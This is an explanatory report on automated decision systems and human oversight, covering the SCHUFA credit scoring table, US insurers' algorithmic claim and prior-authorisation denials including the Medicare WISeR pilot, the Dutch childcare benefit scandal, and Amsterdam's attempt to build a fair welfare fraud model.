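In 2018 the American scoring company FICO released data on home loans and invited researchers to build a black-box model and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. In a later article, she and Joanna Radin reported that the simple and complicated methods differed in accuracy by less than 1%. This is good evidence that a simple model can nearly match a complex one on the usual kind of credit data, but it comes from one dataset. A bank with years of detailed account transactions might gain more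 from a complex model.

Rudin proposes that organisations should not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. As a weaker alternative, she would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the best readable models are. Even the weaker rule would be useful in Germany, because a bank that added its own secret model to the SCHUFA score would have to show how much more accurate that model was than a readable one, if at all.

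### Four objections

Lost accuracy matters to applicants as well as to banks. If a simpler model got one more decision in a hundred wrong, it would make 1,000 more mistakes among 100,000 applicants. Some of these mistakes would give people loans they can't repay, and others would deny loans to people who could repay them. A clear explanation wouldn't get a wrongly refused applicant the loan. But where the loss of accuracy is close to zero, as in Rudin's test, there is little reason to give up the benefits of a readable model.

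People can also game a published model. Rudin replies that a system that is easy to game was probably badly designed, since trying to raise a well-designed credit score should make people better borrowers. This is true of SCHUFA's largest criterion, because people keep its 264 points by paying their bills, but it is less true of others. Keeping an unneeded credit card for 15 years earns 81 points without making anyone more reliable, and some of the people who complained to the advice centres felt they had to avoid switching to cheaper providers. If enough people keep cards for the points, the age of a card will predict less than it does now. Still, a bank can watch for this and SCHUFA can revise its table, whereas fraudsters who learn the rules of a visa system may do damage before anyone notices.

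The third objection is that a model can use harmless-looking facts that stand in for protected traits. SCHUFA says that age, sex, origin and name play no part in the score, according to Jäger. But a 22-year-old who opened an account with an overdraft at 18 gets only 23 of the 69 points for the oldest bank contract, and fewer than 59 of the 81 for a credit card. Her age puts her more than 68 points below the maximum, however carefully she pays. Someone who recently moved to Germany has the same problem and also starts with no points for time at an address. Together, these three criteria are worth 244 points.

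SCHUFA replies that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 still have a "good" or "excellent" score. It also defends the address criterion on statistical grounds, saying that people who moved recently run into payment difficulties more often. Even if that is true on average, it doesn't settle whether it is fair to hold a move for work against a nurse. A readable model can still be unfair, as Amsterdam discovered with one it built to screen for welfare fraud. But anyone can see a readable model's effects and argue about them. A complex model trained on the same data could disadvantage young people just as much, and finding out would take an audit.

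A points table is rigid because each criterion counts the same for everyone. A recent move lowers the score of a nurse with a permanent job as much as that of someone who moved because he could no longer pay the rent. Designers can add rows for combinations of criteria, but every addition makes the table harder to read. Some rules also have odd results. As the published rules are worded, a homeowner who finishes paying off a mortgage loses the 55 points for having one, though owning a home without debt is unlikely to make her a worse borrower.

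### The table and the clerk

A points table gives the same result to everyone with the same data. It lets applicants find errors before they apply, which no clerk can do for them. When the table is wrong, researchers can identify the row responsible, and SCHUFA can correct it for millions of people at once. Automation bias cannot affect how the table calculates the total, although it can affect the clerk who reads it.

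A clerk can consider facts that the table has no row for. The man with €300,000 could show a bank statement, and the nurse could show an employment contract. A clerk can also ask why a bill went unpaid and learn that the reminders went to an old address. But two clerks may judge the same story differently, and some applicants explain themselves better than others.

Rudin points out that a person can combine outside information with a score only if she knows what the score already includes. A clerk who sees that the nurse lost 94 points for moving can decide that a permanent job makes up for them. If she saw only a score of 85.96%, she wouldn't know whether the move had counted, and she might correct for it twice or not at all.

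This suggests using the table to approve people and having a clerk hear from those who would be refused, with both able to see the points. The clerk's time would cost money, and a company selling a phone contract at €10 a month might prefer to lose the customer. For a loan or a flat, spending half an hour of a clerk's time seems reasonable. vzbv similarly calls on lawmakers to create effective arrangements for hardship cases.

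### Is a points table an AI system?

Credit scoring is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, but the list covers only AI systems, and a system counts as AI under the Act only if it infers how to generate its outputs. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

SCHUFA's score is the sum of twelve numbers, which any applicant can add up on paper. The case for calling it AI depends on how those numbers were derived. If a statistical method derived them from millions of payment histories, then the inference took place while SCHUFA was building the score. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI allow for inference at this stage. But they also exclude some uses of long-established methods such as logistic regression because those uses do not go beyond "basic data processing". It is unclear how far that exclusion reaches,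 and only the CJEU can settle the question.

If the table is not AI, the Act's human oversight rules and right to an explanation will not apply to it. Their absence would matter less for a published score than for a secret one, and might encourage companies to choose simple models. Article 22 of the GDPR can cover the score whether or not the table is AI. A bank that feeds the SCHUFA score into its own machine-learning model to assess borrowers can't avoid the Act's rules this way, because that model is a high-risk AI system.

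## Health insurance denials in the United States

Before an American doctor gives a patient a spinal injection or an expensive scan, the patient's insurer often has to agree to pay for it. Insurers call this check prior authorisation. The doctor's office sends medical records, and the insurer decides whether the treatment is medically necessary and meets its other rules. The check can stop useless or risky treatment, but it takes time. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (KFF Health News, 2026) cites a January 2026 poll in which 69% of insured adults considered prior authorisation a burden.

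Software now does part of this work. State insurance regulators reported in 2025 that 84% of commercial insurers used AI tools, though insurers have consistently said they don't use AI to deny requests. As with Canadian visas, software may approve a request, but only a person, in this case a clinician, may deny it.

This division makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave someone in pain. Medical necessity can also depend on details that are hard to capture on a form, such as why an earlier treatment failed. A clinician can weigh these details and call the patient's doctor. Clinicians can also lose their licence for misconduct, which matters because insurers save money when they deny care, so patients need a reviewer who has duties to someone other than the insurer.

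### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. The system checked each claim against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna paid the claims that matched and sent the rest in batches to its doctors, who could deny a whole batch without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

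At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At 15 minutes each, they would take 75,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 200 doctors for the two months. Cigna could not have properly reviewed these claims without hiring many more doctors or denying far fewer.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that used no AI and dealt mostly with common, low-cost procedures. It also said the reviews denied no one care because they took place after treatment. PxDx did review claims for payment rather than requests for prior authorisation, so a wrong denial left the patient with a bill, not an untreated illness. The absence of AI is less reassuring, because a doctor who signs a batch of denials without reading them adds nothing, whether or not AI produced them.

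The doctors' signatures made a mechanical rule look like individual medical judgement. Cigna could have argued that the list was sound and that reading the files would rarely have changed the result. In that case, it could have published the list and let patients check their claims against it, as people in Germany can now check their SCHUFA scores.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a judge let part of the case go ahead. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, wrote in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026.

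### nH Predict and the 1% target

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. In traditional Medicare the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, while in Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers to provide the plans. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, an algorithm from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with a database of about six million other patients.

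The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off care that patients' doctors thought necessary. UnitedHealth responds that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. The company says those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

Both descriptions could be true if the staff who made the decisions had little freedom to depart from the estimate. Potter cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, which is less than five hours for a projected stay of 20 days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so they had a strong personal reason not to override the software, even though they had the authority to. If the target applied to an average across patients, an employee could give one patient three more days only by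 shortening other patients' stays.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith. UnitedHealth has since had to hand over internal information. As of September 2026, no court had decided whether the allegations are true. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar class action.

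### What successful appeals can show

The lawsuit is best known for the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". This figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, of every 100,000 patients denied care, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 had a good case. The true error rate could be far below 90%, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal and some win because their doctor adds a missing document. But the 180 successful appeals would not help any of the other patients.

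The same problem appears on a larger scale across Medicare Advantage. In 2023 the plans made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions and denied 3.2 million requests. About 2.8 million of these denials went unchallenged. Patients or doctors appealed the other 12%, roughly 384,000, and won more than 80% of the appeals.

In a letter to the head of the federal agency that runs Medicare, the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026) and other members of Congress conclude that initial denials were often unfounded. They cite two reports by the health department's inspector general. Appeals overturned 75% of denials in the 2018 report and 95% in the 2026 report, which covered care after a hospital stay.

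For a third report, from 2022, the inspector general's reviewers examined a random sample of denials from one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 75% or 95%, but it still means many people were refused care they were entitled to. A random sample is a better way to estimate how often clinicians sign wrong denials, because an insurer can't make the result more favorable by discouraging appeals.

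### What state laws ask of the clinician

California was the first state to respond to these disputes with a law specifically about AI. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law also bars the software from relying solely on data about a group of people, which is essentially what the families say nH Predict did.

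Other states set different limits. In Nebraska an algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for a denial. An insurer can get around this by adding a token reviewer, a weakness shared by the word "solely" in European data protection law. Texas goes further and forbids automated systems from making a denial even "partly". Read strictly, this could bar a clinician from relying on the software's recommendation, though it would be hard to prove how much the clinician relied on it.

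Arizona's law comes closest to forbidding what Cigna's doctors reportedly did. Since July 2026, it has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing 50 unread claims at once would clearly break this rule, but a director who read each file for 20 seconds and then agreed with the software might still comply.

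None of these four laws sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. They set or leave in place deadlines for insurers, such as California's five business days for ordinary requests. These deadlines protect patients from delay but also put pressure on reviewers. The laws are also weak on records. California lets regulators inspect the software and requires insurers to review its performance periodically. Maryland, which has a similar law, also makes insurers report whether they used AI in their denials. But a regulator would need a log of which documents a clinician opened, and for how long, to show that the clinician considered a patient's history.

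The laws also don't cover many patients. States can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their job. States can't apply these rules to Medicare Advantage either, so California's law would not have helped Lokken even if he had lived there. Federal rules do require an appropriately qualified professional to review Medicare Advantage denials. In February 2024 the government added that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's care.

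### How a request moves through WISeR

Until recently, traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation. This changed in January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of these services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026).

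One of the patients affected is Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma. Every three months he drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for an epidural. On one of these trips, in February, he learned that he now needed approval. He had to go home and come back about a month later, so he spent ten hours driving for one injection.

Curry's clinic can request approval on his behalf by sending his records to the private technology company that is its state's vendor, either directly or through the contractor that normally handles Medicare claims. It can also treat him without asking, but then the vendor reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and the clinic risks not getting paid.

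The vendor's software checks the records against Medicare's existing coverage rules and approves requests that meet them. The head of Humata Health, the vendor for Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that 88% of cases get an "immediate yes" if the clinical data support approval. This figure excludes requests that the software classifies as unsupported by the data, so it isn't an overall approval rate. It also implies that 12% of patients with adequate records have to wait.

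If the software does not approve a request, a clinician with relevant expertise must review it before the vendor can deny it, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The vendor generally has three days to decide, or two if delay could seriously endanger the patient. After a denial, the clinic can resubmit the request as often as it likes and ask for its doctor to speak with the vendor's clinician.

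Appealing is harder because patients and doctors can appeal only a denied claim, and no claim exists until the patient has had the treatment. To appeal, a patient whose request the vendor denied must first get the treatment, after a written warning that Medicare may not pay, and then dispute the bill. A patient who can't take that financial risk cannot appeal.

The usual Medicare contractors still formally approve or reject the claims, but they must follow the vendor's decision. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, concludes that the pilot in effect moves decision-making authority to the vendors.

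### Approvals, errors and delays

The best public figures on approvals come from Texas, where the vendor, Cohere Health, initially approved about 62% of requests. The share rose to 84% after physician review, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90% of requests, though for a different mix of services.

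If physicians were reviewing requests that the software had not approved, they approved 22 of every 38. This would be good evidence that they weren't just accepting the software's results, and it would also mean that the software delayed many patients who qualified. But the figures cover a short period in one state, and some requests may have succeeded the second time because the clinic sent better records.

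Results elsewhere were worse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot and has published about 1,000 pages of them. They show that two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more requests than it approved. In Ohio, the vendor Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. In the first months, a patient's chances of approval could therefore depend on whether a vendor's software was ready as well as on the patient's medical condition.

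Some denials contained mistakes that a careful reader should have caught. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, and the vendor still denied the patient's spinal surgery because of numbness. In Arizona, a doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a denial about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI garbled the records, while Humata's chief executive says he has not heard of any such errors. If the vendors followed CMS's rule, a clinician reviewed both denials and did not correct the mistakes, whether or not AI caused them.

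Many patients waited much longer than three days, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that in February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Hospitals in Washington reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, the Arizona vendor, blamed technical problems and a rushed start.

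Vendors often decide by the deadline but deny the request, so the clinic has to resubmit it, according to a background note from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) that supports repealing the pilot.

When a vendor misses the deadline, the patient keeps waiting even though nobody has signed a denial. A rule that only clinicians may deny care doesn't prevent this delay. CMS could instead treat a request as approved once the deadline passes, as Michigan does for the insurers it regulates. Medicare would then pay for some unnecessary injections, but the vendors would have a good reason to hire enough reviewers. Without other changes, they might also deny more requests hastily to meet the deadline.

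### A share of the savings

CMS normally pays its claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they earn nothing extra by denying a claim. The WISeR vendors instead get a percentage of the money Medicare saves, up to 20% according to EFF. CMS calculates the savings from requests that never lead to a paid claim.

This makes a vendor's income depend on how persistent patients and doctors are. Suppose the vendor wrongly denies an injection. If the clinic resubmits the request and gets it approved, the vendor has done extra work for no pay. If the patient wins an appeal, the vendor loses its payment. But if the clinic gives up, the vendor gets the same share it would have received if the injection had been unnecessary.

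CMS argues that its rules remove the temptation. It audits decisions, can dismiss a vendor that makes too many mistakes, and lowers payments to vendors with low quality scores. However, the records EFF obtained show that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%.

A 10% payment reduction may not deter a vendor from denying valid requests. Suppose an injection costs Medicare $500 and the vendor gets 20%, or $100, for each one it prevents. A vendor that correctly denies 1,000 requests earns $100,000. If it also denies 100 valid requests and none of these denials are reversed, it earns $110,000 before the reduction and $99,000 after it, slightly less than if it had approved them. With 200 such denials, it earns $120,000 before the reduction and $108,000 after it, which is more than it would have earned by approving them. Once the vendor has the lowest possible score, every further denial that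 isn't reversed adds to its income. Only the threat of dismissal or withheld payments would then deter it.

The clinicians who review denials may be on fixed salaries, and CMS describes no bonus for denying care. But the reviewers work for a company that earns nothing from an approval, and that company sets their caseloads and judges their work. CMS's safeguards cover how the vendor is paid but not the targets it sets for its staff. The 1% target at naviHealth and the debt-notice quotas in Australia's Robodebt scheme show how managers can take away a reviewer's independence in practice without changing anyone's formal authority.

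Doctors have a financial interest too. Yaver (2026) strongly criticises the pilot in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but acknowledges that traditional Medicare rewards unnecessary treatment by paying doctors for each service. That is a fair reason to have someone check their requests, but not to pay that person for each denial. CMS could instead pay vendors a fixed fee per review, with a bonus for accuracy in both approvals and denials.

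### Fewer treatments, but which ones?

The pilot reduced treatment. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six states with records from the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer epidural injections than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The difference was largest in the first three months and then shrank.

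Prior authorisation probably caused most of this drop. In *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, Levin-Scherz (2026) points out that the study found no significant change in the use of services that CMS had planned to include in the pilot but never did. He also notes that the records include patients who aren't in Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been even larger.

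The study can't show whether patients lost care they needed. It also doesn't separate denials from delays, or from cases in which a doctor decided a request wasn't worth the trouble. A clinician's review can't protect a patient whose doctor never submits a request. Curry said he might go to Kansas for his next injections to avoid the process, and the data would then show one fewer treatment in Oklahoma.

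### CMS's defence and the fight in Congress

CMS says the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and only checks earlier whether doctors follow them. It argues that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, so stopping them protects patients as well as public money. Its strongest example is skin substitutes. Medicare spent more than 20 times as much on them in 2024 as in 2019, and federal inspectors have warned of fraud.

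Skin substitutes are a weaker argument for this pilot. KFF attributes most of the increase in spending on them to higher prices, which prior authorisation doesn't affect. On the day the pilot started, CMS introduced a fixed nationwide price that it expects to cut this spending by nearly 90%. Most people who have to ask for approval are pain patients like Curry.

Opponents in Congress have tried to end Medicare's prior authorization pilot. In May 2026 GAO decided that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that its notice was only guidance and did not change anyone's rights under Medicare. GAO rejected this because doctors in the six states can't opt out, and because new decision-makers, using new technology and paid in a new way, could change the results. The decision allowed a repeal resolution, which the Senate defeated 46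 to 50 along party lines in July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

The other way to stop the pilot is to cut off its funding. In June a Republican-led House committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal funding for the pilot, but the bill stalled. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December 2026, so lawmakers could try again in the next spending bill. Democrats, who led the repeal effort, take control of both chambers in January.

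EFF's lawsuit, filed in March, has been the most productive court case so far, though it seeks records and would not stop the pilot. CMS has made one concession of its own, postponing prior authorisation for two services, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and tremor.

### Does the clinician's signature protect patients?

If the reported times are right, the doctors' signatures at Cigna could have protected hardly anyone. The number of cases alone would not excuse rushed reviews by the WISeR vendors. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 20,000 denials by two vendors would take 5,000 hours, or about ten full-time clinicians working for three months. The vendors would need more clinicians to review the requests that are approved, but companies of this kind could hire them, so if their clinicians rush, it is because the vendors chose to employ too few.

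Several kinds of data would show whether the clinicians make a difference.

| Measure | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Whether the clinician could have read the file | The reported average for PxDx, but no figures for WISeR |
| Override rate | How often clinicians approve what the software did not | A hint from the Texas approval rates |
| Reversals after resubmission or appeal | How many denials fail when someone contests them | Totals for Medicare Advantage, but no full figures for WISeR |
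| Reviewers' qualifications | Whether they know the treatment in question | The rule that they need relevant expertise, but not who they are |
| Errors in a random sample of denials | How many patients lost care that Medicare covers | The inspector general's 13% for Medicare Advantage, but no audit of WISeR |

In June 2026, Rep. Suzan DelBene's office and the other signatories asked CMS for much of this, including waiting times, reversals, reviewers' specialties and the date of the first public audit. CMS had not yet released comprehensive data on the pilot.

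Like the override rate, most of these measures are weak evidence on their own. Few reversals could mean that the denials are sound or that patients have given up. Long reading times are a good sign, but they don't rule out automation bias.

The random sample has none of these problems and would take little time. Independent doctors could check 250 denials from each of the six vendors in 375 hours, at 15 minutes per denial. For a vendor with an error rate of 13%, the estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. CMS already audits the vendors' decisions, so it could draw the samples at random and publish the results by vendor. To learn whether the clinicians or the software caused the errors, it would also have to record what the software recommended before each clinician signed.

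## Welfare fraud screening in the Netherlands

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used software to screen applications for childcare benefit, much as the Medicare pilot screens requests for treatment. The software approved applications with low risk scores and sent the riskiest ones to officials, who decided whether the parents were entitled to the money. Over the following years the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and in January 2021 the Dutch government resigned over the scandal.

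### One hundred files a month

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income, and works out the final amount later. It introduced a risk classification model to catch mistakes before the money went out, so that parents would not face large repayments.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model and published its findings in July 2020 as *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Training the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications produced a scorecard with a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each indicator carried points, and the total was converted to a risk score between 0 and 1. Every month the model scored all the applications, and the 100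 with the highest scores went to officials for a manual check.

An official could check the details alone, phone the parents, ask for documents or invite them to the office. The authority could withhold payment in the meantime. If the official accepted the application, the parents received the benefit and any overdue payments.

The officials did not know why the model had selected a file, because the system showed them none of the indicators behind the score. If they had seen that a long journey to the childcare centre had raised the score, they might have resolved the question with one phone call. Instead, they knew only that the application was one of the month's most suspicious, and had to find the problem themselves. They also could not see that the parent's nationality had added to the score.

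Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box. The officials and the parents could not see how it worked, but it was a scorecard, which is one of the easier types of model to understand, and the tax authority could have shown it to its own staff.

### Dutch or not Dutch

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The head of the benefits division told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. On a scorecard from May 2018, the points assigned for having and not having Dutch nationality differed by nine.

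Nationality is somewhat relevant to childcare benefit, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands legally. But the model had no indicator for legal residence, so foreigners with a valid permit got the same points for nationality as those without one. The data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the tax authority's handling of nationality data, Computable reports.

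In 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Two years later, the head of the benefits division conceded that the authority's earlier statements were partly wrong and incomplete. The authority had dropped nationality as an indicator in October 2018, but only because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. Nothing in that procedure would have removed the indicator if it had still been predictive.

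Officials also used nationality without the model. When they suspected organised fraud, they searched their databases for people of the same nationality. Amnesty International describes an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians that led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Even if everyone in the alert had committed fraud, they would have made up less than 3% of the people under investigation.

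### From a missing signature to a debt

Even if a parent had not lied, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid her because a signature was missing from the childcare contract or she had paid her own share of the costs late. Officials could label parents as fraudsters however small the mistake. If a parent with this label owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which ruled out repayment in instalments. It used the threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

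The state paid up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income families. A mother in such a family with costs of €10,000 a year might receive €9,600 and have to pay €400 herself. If she paid only €300, a proportionate authority might have asked for about €100 back, but under the "all-or-nothing" approach she owed the full €9,600. A high-income parent, who got back a third of the same costs, would have owed about €3,300 for the same mistake.

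Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer. Some lost their jobs or homes, and some marriages broke down. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. The government promised at least €30,000 to everyone it had wrongly accused.

### How much depended on the model

Journalists, including Lighthouse Reports in *The Limits of Ethical AI*, have given the algorithm a "leading role" in the scandal, while Amnesty International describes it as a small but important part. Amnesty's description fits the numbers better. At 100 files a month, the model would have selected about 7,200 applications from 2013 to 2018. Even if every one had led to a false accusation, most of the 42,000 people would have got into trouble some other way. The monthly number may have varied, but only a number several times higher would change this conclusion.

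A parliamentary inquiry published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, in December 2020 mainly blamed the law and the people who applied it. Cabinet and parliament had passed a very harsh law without a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in individual cases. The finance ministry then ran the benefit as a mass process, treated parents as groups and reclaimed either the full amount or nothing. The inquiry also criticised the courts, according to the trade publication Nextens. The chair of a second inquiry, van Nispen (2024), said that lawmakers had left a crucial article of the benefits law unclear and that this contributed to the all-or-nothing approach.

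Financial pressure made things worse because the tax authority had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself. This gave it a reason to reclaim as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were right.

All of this would have ruined families even if the authority had picked files at random. An official could correctly find that a signature was missing, and the mother would still owe €9,600. Human reviewers cannot protect anyone from a harsh rule unless they have the power to depart from it. But the model helped determine who faced the rule, and it made parents without Dutch nationality more likely to face it.

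### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, worked on the story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

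When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of applications, and in more than half of these investigations the city finds no wrongdoing. The city wanted the Smart Check algorithm to take over this first screening, flag fewer people and find more errors among them. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

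Amsterdam was unusually open about the project. It gave the journalists its code and documents when they first asked, and ran their tests on confidential data that it could not legally share. Rotterdam, by contrast, told them it had never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Because Amsterdam ran the tests itself, the journalists had to place some trust in its figures. The city could not reproduce all its earlier results exactly, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

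Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each fact about an applicant. The savings curve, for example, shows how much each level of savings raises or lowers the risk score. The model adds up these amounts, so a caseworker can see which facts led to a flag. Its fifteen curves are harder to understand than a table of points, but they show the actual calculation.

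The 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, number of registered addresses and any previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications with a score above 0.56 went for further investigation.

After the model flagged an application, people were supposed to make every decision. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. The city wrote work instructions to counter automation bias and trained its staff. Caseworkers could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

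### Four ways to count a wrong flag

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then tested it on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The table shows the first version's results, published by Lighthouse Reports, for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. A "sound" application is one that did not need investigating.

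| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The third row suggests a bias against Dutch applicants, and the other three suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. But applicants who filled in the form correctly have more reason to care about the last row, where the difference is 70%.

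No reweighting could have closed all these gaps. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch applications needed investigating. Suppose a new model flagged 70% of the faulty applications and 30% of the sound ones in both groups. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would flag 329 correctly and 159 wrongly, so 33% of its flags would be wrong. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 420 correctly and 120 wrongly, so 22% would be wrong. Sound applications would be flagged at the same rate in both groups, but flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong more often. Any model that makes mistakes will face this kind of conflict as long as the share of faulty applications differs between the groups.

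Even those rates are uncertain. They depend on investigators' judgement of which applications deserved attention, and the city admitted that this was partly subjective.

### Reweighting the past

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. As a simplified example, suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom filed faulty applications, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. If each faulty Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each faulty non-Western case as 0.83, both groups appear to have 50 faulty applications. The weights are reversed for sound applications. Nationality is not an input to the model, but the new weights make facts that correlate with nationality less useful for predicting faulty applications.

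In tests, this worked for the groups the city had targeted. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. For each of three comparisons, the table shows which group was wrongly flagged more often, from the caseworkers' own decisions through to the live pilot.

| Comparison | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | About equal | Dutch |
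| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Children | Not examined | Parents | Parents, by more than before | Parents |

The city did not include parents in its own bias tests, so it could not know that reweighting had made things worse for them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about this kind of side effect. He argued that a model that treats migrants fairly on average can still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes.

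### The live pilot

For a few months in 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and its flags now had consequences. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. Its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' flags.

The model probably flagged too many applications because more than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The model in the earlier example flags 70% of faulty applications and 30% of sound ones. If 500 of 1,000 applications are faulty, it flags 350 correctly and 150 wrongly, but if only 70 are faulty, it flags 49 correctly and 279 wrongly. The pilot's results were less extreme, and Lighthouse Reports thinks raising the threshold above 0.56 could easily have fixed the problem.

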